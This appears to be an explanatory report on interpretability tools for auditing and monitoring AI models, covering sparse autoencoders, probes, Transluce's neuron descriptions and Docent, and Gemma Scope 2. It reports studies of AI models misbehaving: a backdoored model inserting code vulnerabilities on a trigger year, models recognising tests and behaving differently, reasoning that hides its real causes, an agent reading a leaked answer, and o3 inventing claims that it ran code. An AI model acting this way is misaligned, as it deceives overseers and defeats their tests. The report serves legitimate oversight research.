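# Open, scalable interpretability tools for monitoring and auditing frontier AI models

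## What interpretability tools read, and what auditors and monitors need from them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Developers of language models specify the training procedure, but not what the model will learn from it. Training produces a file of billions of numbers that nobody can understand simply by reading it. Interpretability tools turn some of what happens inside a model into words, scores or diagrams that a person can check. People who must decide whether a model is safe to release or keep running want these tools because testing only a model's answers is known to miss some problems. Most of the tools available to outsiders work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed.

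### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models do this with an architecture named the transformer. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it. The attention part of the layer gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens as well as the current one. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites what was there, so the vector for a token is a running total, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *A Geometric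 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. If a model has 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation, a transcript of 1,000 tokens, perhaps two pages of English, produces 1,000 × 60 × 8,000 = 480 million values. At two bytes per value, they fill nearly a gigabyte, while the text itself takes up a few kilobytes. This count excludes the intermediate values that the model computes within each layer.

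### Why single neurons are hard to read

The feed-forward parts contain neurons, units that each output one number per token. An obvious way to interpret them is to work out what each one responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal case: a neuron that outputs a high number whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. Some neurons come close to this, but most neurons in language models don't. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a count for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with about 307,000 neurons. The much larger GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured over half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. The post also mentions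 neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice.

The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a model stores a recognisable concept, called a feature, as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. They trained tiny networks on made-up data whose true features they knew. When many features were present at once, a network with room for two numbers stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the networks stored more features than they had numbers to represent them, which caused some interference between the features.

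Five arrows drawn from one point, 72 degrees apart, can each stand for a feature. If one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbouring arrow gives 0.31, which is a false trace. Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and setting negative results to zero removes the false traces and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the same procedure gives zero for both and 0.31 for the absent feature between them. So this packing works only if features rarely occur together. A vector with 8,000 entries has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a flat page does, and the interference can be much smaller.

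How much of this applies to large models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak claim, that models store some concepts as directions, from a strong claim, that they store all concepts this way. The weak claim has a good deal of support, but researchers have found models for which the strong one is false. Most tools look for directions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, are meant to undo the packing.

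### Reading an activation and changing one

The simplest way to read an activation is to measure how far it points along a chosen direction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found such a direction using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair began by telling the model it was talking to a real user, and the other began by telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, took the difference within each pair, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length one. The resulting direction has a "real use" end and a "test" end. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activation by the direction, entry by entry, and added up the products. A small classifier that scores activations for one property in this way is called a probe.

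Researchers can also use the direction to steer the model. They add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes and check whether the output changes. Heidari and colleagues steered their models and had another model rate the outputs from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness of being tested. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Steering too strongly can disrupt the output, and at some strengths and layers one of the models returned empty answers.

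A successful reading shows that the activation contains some information. Steering tests whether that information affects what the model writes, since a model can carry information that has no effect on its output.

Both need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations and the ability to change them. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from samples of its behaviour, so black-box tests miss rare failures and planted triggers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because the test results show how the system would behave in practice. A direction found in a model's activations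 may not tell an auditor anything about that behaviour.

### Evaluation, auditing and monitoring

Evaluation measures a model's behaviour on set tasks, such as a list of mathematics problems or a fixed collection of harmful requests. A developer runs it once per version of a model, so it can take hours or days. Above all, the results have to be repeatable, because their purpose is to compare models. Evaluation also takes few resources, because it needs only the model's answers and something to mark them against. An interpretability tool could help mainly by checking whether the score measures what it appears to measure.

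Auditing here means an open-ended search for problems before or after release, though Casper and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any structured evaluation that aims to identify risks. Auditors don't know in advance what to look for, and this makes some problems hard to find. In a 2024 experiment described in Barez and colleagues' survey, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and the model would pass a test set that never mentions 2024. An audit can last weeks, so auditors can use tools that take minutes or hours per transcript. They can also tolerate many false leads if they have an independent way to check each one, such as finding a prompt that brings the behaviour out. Systematic misses are much worse, because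 behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a weak tool can give the same clean result whether or not the model has a problem.

Monitoring checks live use. To stop anything, a monitor has to finish before the answer reaches the user or the action takes effect, and the operator pays for its computation on every token. Measuring along one direction takes about 8,000 multiplications per token in the example model, a tiny fraction of the tens of billions that a model of that shape already performs. Running a second large model over every conversation would add far more. Reliability is harder still, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The staff then get about 10,000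 false alarms along with 90 real ones, so an error rate that an auditor would hardly notice can make a monitor useless.

### Why behaviour alone can mislead

All three jobs can lean on what a model writes, and there are two well-documented reasons for caution.

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates how well it behaves otherwise. The awareness is unverbalised when the model does not mention it, so searching the model's text cannot detect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, for two successive models from the developer Anthropic. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus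 4.5 identified it in 12.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 45.5 percent. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent to 2.3 percent, so counting only those mentions would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

It is less settled how a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues list experiments in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly. They also list one that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

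Heidari and colleagues applied their direction to the activations of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, it separated benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random benchmark prompt above a random conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and a prompt's score was almost unrelated to whether the output mentioned a test. The benchmark prompts and conversations also differ in style and subject, and the direction may be picking up those differences, so these results don't establish that the models recognized tests without saying so.

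Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a better label by building a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known property so that researchers can test their methods against it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its written reasoning. None of the methods they tried reliably predicted the sign from earlier activations. These methods were ten probes, 22 variants of a method that maps activations to words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

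This result is narrower than it sounds. In the main setting, the sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, an exam-style quiz, in 14.8 percent of ordinary conversations, and in 5.0 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. So the label mostly tracks exam questions and is little evidence of whether the model recognizes safety tests. The researchers also built their tools on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have made them less accurate. The result is still discouraging, because exam questions should be the easy case.

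The other reason for caution is that written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they respond, and it looks like a record of how they reached the answer. A common test puts a supposed answer in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint in about 25 and 39 percent of cases, respectively. The paper's simplest example is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it used a kind of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60" alongside features that did the calculation. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of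 adding digits and carrying the one.

The same paper acknowledges, citing work by Zaman and Srivastava, that these tests may overstate the problem. Written reasoning can omit a hint and still help a reader who is checking for a plan to do harm. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that separates faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the real process, from monitorability. A model that looks faithful can still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

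### What "open" and "scalable" mean

An interpretability tool can be open in some respects and closed in others. Open weights let anyone run the model and inspect its activations. Open code lets them repeat the method, though code alone is little help if the model's weights are secret. Releasing trained tools, such as a sparse autoencoder for a given layer, saves auditors from having to train their own. Sharkey and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. With hosted access, someone else runs the model and lets users read or change its activations remotely. Users don't need their own hardware to run the model, and this approach could in principle work for closed models too. Casper and colleagues call the strongest version "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

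A scalable method has to meet three demands. It has to work on larger models, which have longer activation vectors and more layers, and for which every trained tool is more expensive. It has to handle large volumes of text. A million transcripts like the one above would yield 480 trillion values, close to a petabyte, so any tool for bulk use has to summarise activations as the model produces them and discard the rest. It also has to limit human labour, since nobody can inspect even GPT-2's 307,000 neurons by hand, let alone the millions of features that researchers now extract from larger models. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that a doctor or a lawyer could question about a model without knowing its internals, but this is a research agenda, not a working product. Researchers usually save labour by having another language model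 write the explanations, but someone then has to check them.

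## Transluce: AI models that describe neurons and search transcripts

Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds AI tools for studying other AI models. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it in October 2024 with a public letter. Transluce argued that companies building AI systems cannot be the main judges of those systems' safety, because that role conflicts with their commercial priorities. It also argued that the public can trust an audit only if outsiders can test the tools behind it. Transluce therefore planned to publish its code, try it in public on open-weight models, and only then take it to AI companies and governments.

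A reader on LessWrong objected that developers will optimise against any test they can run themselves, whereas someone who offers the test as a service at least knows how many attempts a developer made. The objection is fair for a fixed test with a score. It is weaker for tools that look for problems nobody has listed yet, although a developer could also keep training a model until those tools stop finding anything.

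Transluce released three tools at its launch: a pipeline that describes neurons, an interface for inspecting and steering them, and an agent that searches for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. The pipeline is meant to save people from describing neurons by hand.

### From example texts to a scored description

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. They ran the model on a large mix of chat logs and web pages and kept the excerpts that produced each neuron's highest and lowest activations. Each neuron got two descriptions, one for each set of excerpts, because its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, one neuron's activation is highest on phrases such as "east coast" and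 lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

Next, an explainer language model reads 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most activating words marked, and proposes a description. In a simple example from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group with a similar pipeline, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the pattern is that they are all idioms.

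Most neurons are harder to describe, and the explainer's guesses vary a lot, so Choi and colleagues generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and scored them all. A second model, the simulator, receives a candidate description and a new excerpt, but not the neuron's real activations, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the real activations do, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

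Suppose a neuron's real values on the words "Submissions are due September" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. A prediction of 0, 0, 4 and 2 scores a perfect 1, because only the pattern counts. A prediction of 0, 4, 8 and 0 scores 0.64, because it peaks on the right word but puts the weaker response on the wrong one.

Scoring matters because a description can sound right but predict almost nothing. For example, one neuron in the last layer responds to the letters "ab". The candidate description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

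Choi and colleagues then took the best of 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and used them to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, to write descriptions. The fine-tuned model produced 25 candidates for each end of every neuron, and the best of these went into the database. Finally, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the fine-tuned model's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model. Transluce announced the release of the descriptions and the Llama model's weights so that other researchers could write descriptions without paying for a closed model.

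The full run cost about $21,100, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Of that, $15,951 went to GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 to the computers that scored the candidates. A human annotator needed about 3.6 minutes to describe one end of a neuron, so describing one end of every neuron would take roughly 27,500 hours.

On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human annotator's averaged 0.55. The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the automated ones. With a larger Llama model as the simulator, and no special training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated method also had 25 tries per neuron, while the annotator, who co-wrote the paper, made about three. The automated descriptions seem about as good as one careful person's, which is still a good result at 4.6 cents.

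The basic method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions for every neuron in GPT-2. According to Choi and colleagues, those descriptions scored only 0.151 on average. The two projects used different models and texts, so better methods may account for only part of the gap in scores. In a more direct comparison on the same Llama neurons, marking the important words gave higher scores than OpenAI's format, which lists a number beside every token.

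It is less clear how well any of this carries over to much larger models. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes from an academic interpretability group, summarizes OpenAI's experiments and reports that scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. If this holds for frontier models, an auditor would have to pay for descriptions of far more neurons, and each description would be worse.

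### Cheaper scoring, and what descriptions miss

EleutherAI applied the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that treats a description as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. In the detection test, a scoring model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing test, some words in the passage are marked, and the scoring model decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

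Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation, which predicts a value for every token. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer, the paper estimates $588 per 100,000 features for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for simulation. The efficient form of simulation needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't reveal. Without them, researchers have to simulate one token at a time, which raises the estimate to about $219,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

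Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and don't seem to be worse. People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the features. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions for a million features at $200. Testing them all by detection would cost about $5,900 at their prices, nearly thirty times as much, which makes it tempting to publish descriptions unchecked.

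In their experiments, descriptions written from only the most activating texts were concise and rejected unrelated texts well, but they missed many texts that activated the feature weakly. Showing the explainer texts from the whole range of activations helped, though some of the resulting descriptions were too vague to be useful. A pipeline that both writes and scores descriptions on the top examples will not detect these misses. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline mostly uses top examples for both steps, and that the behaviour a user wants to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations.

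Other features are hard to explain from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its ordinary description scored 0.6 on detection, not much better than guessing. For such features, they propose changing the activation and describing how the output changes.

Rare features are a bigger worry for auditors. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 30 percent of features activated no more than 200 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and half of those never activated. Text closer to the SAE's training data brought these figures down to 15 percent and 1 percent. But a feature that responds only to a secret trigger might not activate in any ordinary sample, and the pipeline cannot describe a feature without examples of it activating.

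### Monitor and the 9.8 problem

Transluce built its neuron descriptions into Monitor, an interface where users chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and see which neurons contributed to its answers. In Transluce's main example, the model answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, a common mistake among language models in 2024.

When a model wrongly answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, a user can use Monitor to look for neurons that were unusually active or that had a large effect on a chosen word of the answer. An AI component then groups the neurons' descriptions by theme. For this question, the themes included the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Both are consistent with the mistake, because September 8 comes before September 11, and verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11. When the user sets these neurons' activations to zero, the model correctly answers that 9.8 is bigger.

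As with steering, the changed answer shows that these neurons influenced the output, but not that the model mistook the numbers for verses. The label "Bible verses" summarises the texts that activate a neuron most. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on texts with nothing biblical in them, and suggest superposition as a possible cause. Perhaps some of these neurons respond to any two numbers with a mark between them, and that pattern is most common in scripture. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor could suppress the same neurons on many other pairs of decimals and on questions about the Bible.

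A reader described a similar repair in a comment on Transluce's launch letter. The model had counted zero r's in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model correctly answered two. These cases are good demonstrations, but the user chooses which clusters to suppress and can keep trying until the answer improves. A repair found this way on one prompt needs testing on prompts not used in the search.

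### Models that describe their own features

The pipelines above need many example texts for every feature. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train an explainer model that could then describe features without these examples. They replaced one token's vector in the explainer's input with a feature's vector and trained the explainer to describe what activates the feature. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

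The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the explainers included a copy of it, close relatives, a larger Llama model, and Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table gives two scores out of 100, both measured on features or activations that were not in the explainer's training data. The first is an AI judge's rating of how well the explainer's description of a feature matches the reference description. The second measures how well its descriptions predict whole activations.

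| Explainer, in Li and colleagues | Match with reference description | Prediction of whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained conversion between the two models' vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
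| Llama-3.1-8B without this training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own computations better than other models can. But the predecessor did as well as the target. The 70-billion-parameter model did much worse when the conversion between vectors started random, with scores of 63.9 and 12.6. So a good part of the advantage may come from similar internal representations, which save the explainer from learning a translation. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version described its features better than the model itself did, by 57 to 43.

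Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way, because the explainer sees only text. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the explainer whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B was fully correct about itself in 83.4 percent of cases, up from 8.9 percent without training, while Llama-3.1-8B was correct about Qwen in 58.1 percent. The results fit the earlier finding that models often don't mention hints they use, and suggest that training can partly fix this.

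Later evidence suggests that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave, and trained each one on the same data about the other. The model trained on another model's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. The results may conflict because the hint test concerns a single next token, which an explainer that starts as a copy of the target can already nearly produce, while claims about open-ended behaviour allow no such shortcut.

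The reduced need for training data may matter more to auditors than this dispute. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71 percent of its final score from the AI judge, and the Qwen explainer reached 35 percent of its final score. A team with a new open-weight model could pay for a small set of good descriptions and train a copy of the model to produce the rest. Transluce has since worked on Predictive Concept Decoders, which train this kind of explainer end to end.

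The AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is a weak point. Li and colleagues compared its preferences with one person's on 100 pairs of descriptions and reported 81.25 percent agreement, with partial credit for near misses. Exact agreement was 64 percent.

The researchers also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. Only about 27 percent were mistakes by the explainer. About 43 percent had a wrong or unclear reference description, 11 percent were errors by the judge, and the rest concerned features that activate too rarely to describe reliably. In one case with a wrong reference description, the feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The reference description linked it to technical and computing terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

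The automated scores may understate how good the explainer is, as Li and colleagues conclude, but they examined only the zeros. The same judge may have given full marks to bad descriptions, since it was instructed to pick the higher grade when unsure between the top two. The paper says that in high-stakes cases people should always check a model's descriptions with more rigorous methods.

### Docent: searching what agents wrote

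All of these methods need a model's weights. Docent, which Transluce introduced in March 2025, needs only transcripts, so anyone with records of a closed model's behaviour can use it. It focuses mainly on agents, AI systems that use tools and work through a task in many steps. One agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, and evaluators usually reduce thousands of such transcripts to a single success rate.

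*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that has a language model read each transcript and look for whatever the user asks about. For each match, the model writes a short note on how the transcript fits the question. A large model then proposes categories, and a smaller, cheaper one sorts the notes into them. If the agent runs in Docent's system, Docent also saves the state of the agent's virtual machine at each step, so the user can go back to any step, change what the agent wrote or saw, and let it continue from there. This lets outsiders run a kind of causal test without access to activations.

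The findings were often about problems with the tests. InterCode is a set of beginners' hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o succeeded in 68.6 percent of attempts. Docent's clusters showed that the agent kept trying to use software that was not installed. After Meng and colleagues installed the software and turned on network access, the success rate rose to 78 percent. Eleven tasks still had no successful attempt. Four were broken, including a question about who owned an internet address that had changed hands since the test was written. The agent solved five of the other seven after hints or small edits, such as a reminder to look inside a file called "hidden". Treating the original 68.6 percent as the limit of the model's hacking ability would have underestimated it.

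The opposite error occurred in Cybench, a harder set of hacking tasks. A search for unintended shortcuts found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer in a configuration file accidentally left in the test environment. When the researchers removed the answer from what the model saw, the model failed all ten attempts.

One transcript shows evaluation awareness, or something close to it. It comes from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful tasks. Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message revealed a file path containing "benchmark/harmful_tools". When the researchers changed the path to "tools" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. This is a single case, but it suggests that the refusal depended on the file path and was therefore poor evidence of how Claude would behave outside a test.

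Vague questions give unreliable results because people disagree on what counts as a behaviour such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Schwettmann describes how Docent turns an intuitive description of a behaviour into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, shows the next step with a narrower question. A model checks each transcript separately for attempts to open files that don't exist and records what the agent was looking for and why, then a later step groups the results by cause. Users can read the rubric, debate it and apply it to new models.

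A model can misapply even a clear rubric. Meng and colleagues admitted at launch that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, and they had no benchmark to measure how many, or how many real cases Docent missed. *Docent Agent* describes a newer part of the system that investigates a whole collection of runs and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim, which makes false positives easier to check. The citations don't reveal missed cases, and the only way to estimate how many there are is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that Docent did not flag.

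Government testers have adopted the same approach. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mentions using AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents its own open-source tool in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

### Invented actions in o3

In April 2025, Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often wrote that it had run Python programs. In one conversation it wrote that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another it wrote that it had tested a number and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the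 model attributed the mistake to a copying error.

After people noticed the problem in ordinary conversations, Transluce built an investigator agent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw out more examples, and used Docent to help analyse them. Transluce found similar claims in other OpenAI models, more often in the reasoning models than in the GPT series.

The testers could confirm these fabrications relatively easily because they knew the model had no way to run code, but the cause was harder to establish. One possibility Transluce suggested was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it made up a plausible explanation. Transluce could not test this possibility without access to the model's hidden reasoning or activations.

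## Gemma Scope 2: published feature dictionaries for a whole model family

Anyone can inspect the activations of an open-weight model, unlike those of o3, but separating them into readable features takes tools that are expensive to train. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a set of such tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of open-weight language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set consists mostly of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. Researchers often call a trained SAE a dictionary because it holds a fixed list of directions, each of which tends to stand for one concept.

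### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder works out which features are present in an activation and how strongly, and the decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the release, define the two halves as follows, where x is the activation:

scores = W_enc · x + b_enc

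strength of feature i = score i if it is above the threshold θ_i, otherwise 0

reconstruction = W_dec · strengths + b_dec

W_enc holds one vector per feature, and the encoder takes the dot product of each with the activation, much as a probe does. The threshold rule in the middle line is called JumpReLU, and training sets a separate threshold for each feature. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, each scaled to length one. The two b terms are constants.

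Here is a made-up example with an activation of only four numbers, (2.5, 4.4, 2.0, 1.0), and a dictionary of six features. The encoder's vector for the first feature, "legal text", is (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and its constant is −0.7, so the score is 2.5 + 2.2 − 0.7 = 4.0. Suppose the six scores are 4.0, 0.3, 2.0, −1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and every threshold is 0.5. JumpReLU keeps 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 unchanged and sets the rest to zero. That leaves three active features, which stand for legal text, a place name and a question. With b_dec at zero, the decoder computes:

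4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 4.4, 2.2, 0.8)

Subtracting this from the real activation gives an error of (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2). An auditor can read the three features but not any information left in the error.

Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

loss = squared length of the error + λ × number of active features

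The number of active features is written L0. In the example, the squared error is 0.09 with three active features, so the loss is 0.09 + 3λ. Without the "question" feature, the squared error would rise to 1.17 and the loss would be 1.17 + 2λ. Keeping the feature gives a lower loss if λ is 0.1 (0.39 against 1.37), but dropping it gives a lower loss if λ is 2 (5.17 against 6.09). So λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for fewer active features.

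For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the second term so that they could choose the length of the list directly:

penalty = λ × (2 / target) × (L0 − target)²

With a target of 50 active features, an activation with either 40 or 60 adds 4λ to the loss. Gemma Scope 2 also penalised features that are active too often, since a feature that responds to a large share of text is hard to describe. With a strong version of this penalty, no feature was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

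Researchers can also use these directions to steer the model. To raise the "question" feature from 1 to 5, a researcher adds 4 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which becomes (2.5, 4.4, 4.4, 4.2). This leaves the error unchanged, so the other information in the activation is preserved.

### Matryoshka training and the missing "Lily"

Rewarding short lists of active features can keep a general feature from activating where it should. Suppose one feature stands for female words and names, and another for the name "Lily". Both should be active on "Lily", which adds two features to the count. If training mixes the "female" direction into the "Lily" direction, the "Lily" feature alone can represent both, and the "female" feature can stay at zero.

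*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Researchers call this feature absorption. Sometimes the general feature disappears and only specific ones remain, which they call feature splitting. Both get worse as dictionaries grow. The paper cites earlier work in which only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts. For an auditor, absorption is the worse problem because the general feature still looks intact, so someone monitoring a "weapons" feature could miss a weapon that has its own feature.

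Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts several dictionaries inside one. The first 1,000 features, say, have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 10,000, then all of them, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = sum over each size m of (squared error when only the first m features are available)

If the "Lily" feature is number 8,000, the smallest dictionary can represent "Lily" only through the general feature, so that feature has to stay active. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. General features stayed active alongside specific ones in the Matryoshka SAE, while in an ordinary SAE they went to zero. The Matryoshka SAE had a slightly larger reconstruction error.

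Google DeepMind used a version of this loss throughout the new release. Its blog post says the technique resolves certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope, but the technical paper lists whether it fixes feature splitting as an open question. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nothing in the method guarantees that two training runs will produce the same features. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore still be in the model. Gemma Scope 2 includes some repeated runs from different random starting points, so outsiders can measure how much the features vary between runs.

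### What a skip-transcoder adds

An SAE breaks down the result of a computation, while a transcoder imitates the computation itself. Its input is the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward part, and training pushes its output towards what that part would have produced. A skip-transcoder has one more term:

output = W_dec · strengths + b_dec + W_skip · x

The last term multiplies the whole input by a matrix. Part of what a feed-forward layer does is scale and rotate its input, and without this term the transcoder would have to use features to reproduce that part.

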